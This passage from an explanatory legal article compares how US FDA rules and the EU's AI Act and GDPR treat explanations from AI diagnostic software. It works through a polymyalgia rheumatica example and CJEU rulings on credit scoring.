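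The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful. An article showing that people with similar finances often miss payments might support the low rating, but it wouldn't meet this requirement. The Court did not require a full mechanistic explanation, since a company can produce a counterfactual explanation by rerunning the model with altered inputs.

Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its methods were trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling applies to the current GDPR. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, separate proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect in July 2026.

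### One diagnosis under both systems

Suppose a 68-year-old woman has had stiff, aching shoulders every morning for six weeks, and a blood test shows inflammation. Her doctor enters these facts into a program, which suggests polymyalgia rheumatica, an inflammatory disease that doctors usually treat with steroids. The program cites a guideline that lists all these features, but the program can't show how it reached the diagnosis.

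In the United States, the program meets the first condition because it uses a finished blood test result, not a signal from the laboratory instrument. It meets the second because symptoms, test results and guidelines are all medical information. Under the third, it could list several possible diagnoses, or give one if the alternatives are very unlikely.

The fourth condition is harder to meet. If the program chose the diagnosis first and then searched for a guideline, the guideline supports the diagnosis but wasn't its basis. The FDA's guidance doesn't address this situation. The developer could argue that the doctor can still compare her patient with the guideline and reach her own conclusion, which is the condition's purpose. But the mammography example suggests that the program may fail the condition if it can't identify the variables that influenced its answer. A program that matches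 the patient to the guideline first and bases its suggestion on the match would be much more likely to meet the condition.

In the European Union, the program would usually be a medical device whatever evidence it showed, because it informs a diagnosis for a particular patient. From August 2028, Article 13 of the AI Act will entitle the hospital to information about the program's accuracy and limits, and Article 14 will require a design that lets the doctor interpret and override its suggestion. The guideline can help her interpret the suggestion and decide whether to override it, but she also needs to know what information the program had, as with the mole that doubled in size.

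The FDA's fourth condition concerns what a professional can review, and gives the patient no right to an explanation. In Europe, Article 86 doesn't apply because the program isn't on the Annex III list, and the GDPR right normally doesn't apply either because the doctor makes the decision. Laws on consent and medical records may still entitle the patient to reasons for her treatment.

That could change if the doctor approved every suggestion without considering it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A patient could argue that the same applies to a diagnosis her doctor merely confirms. It is uncertain whether this argument would succeed, because the case concerned lending. If it did, over-reliance would have legal consequences as well as medical risks.

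If the GDPR right did apply, the guideline that helped the doctor would not satisfy it. The right exists partly so that people can challenge automated decisions, and the patient can't challenge how the program used her data if she learns only what the guideline recommends. The hospital might instead tell her that the program would have suggested a different diagnosis if her blood test had been normal. The doctor can't decide on steroids from that statement alone, but the patient would know to dispute the blood test if the laboratory had mixed up her sample.
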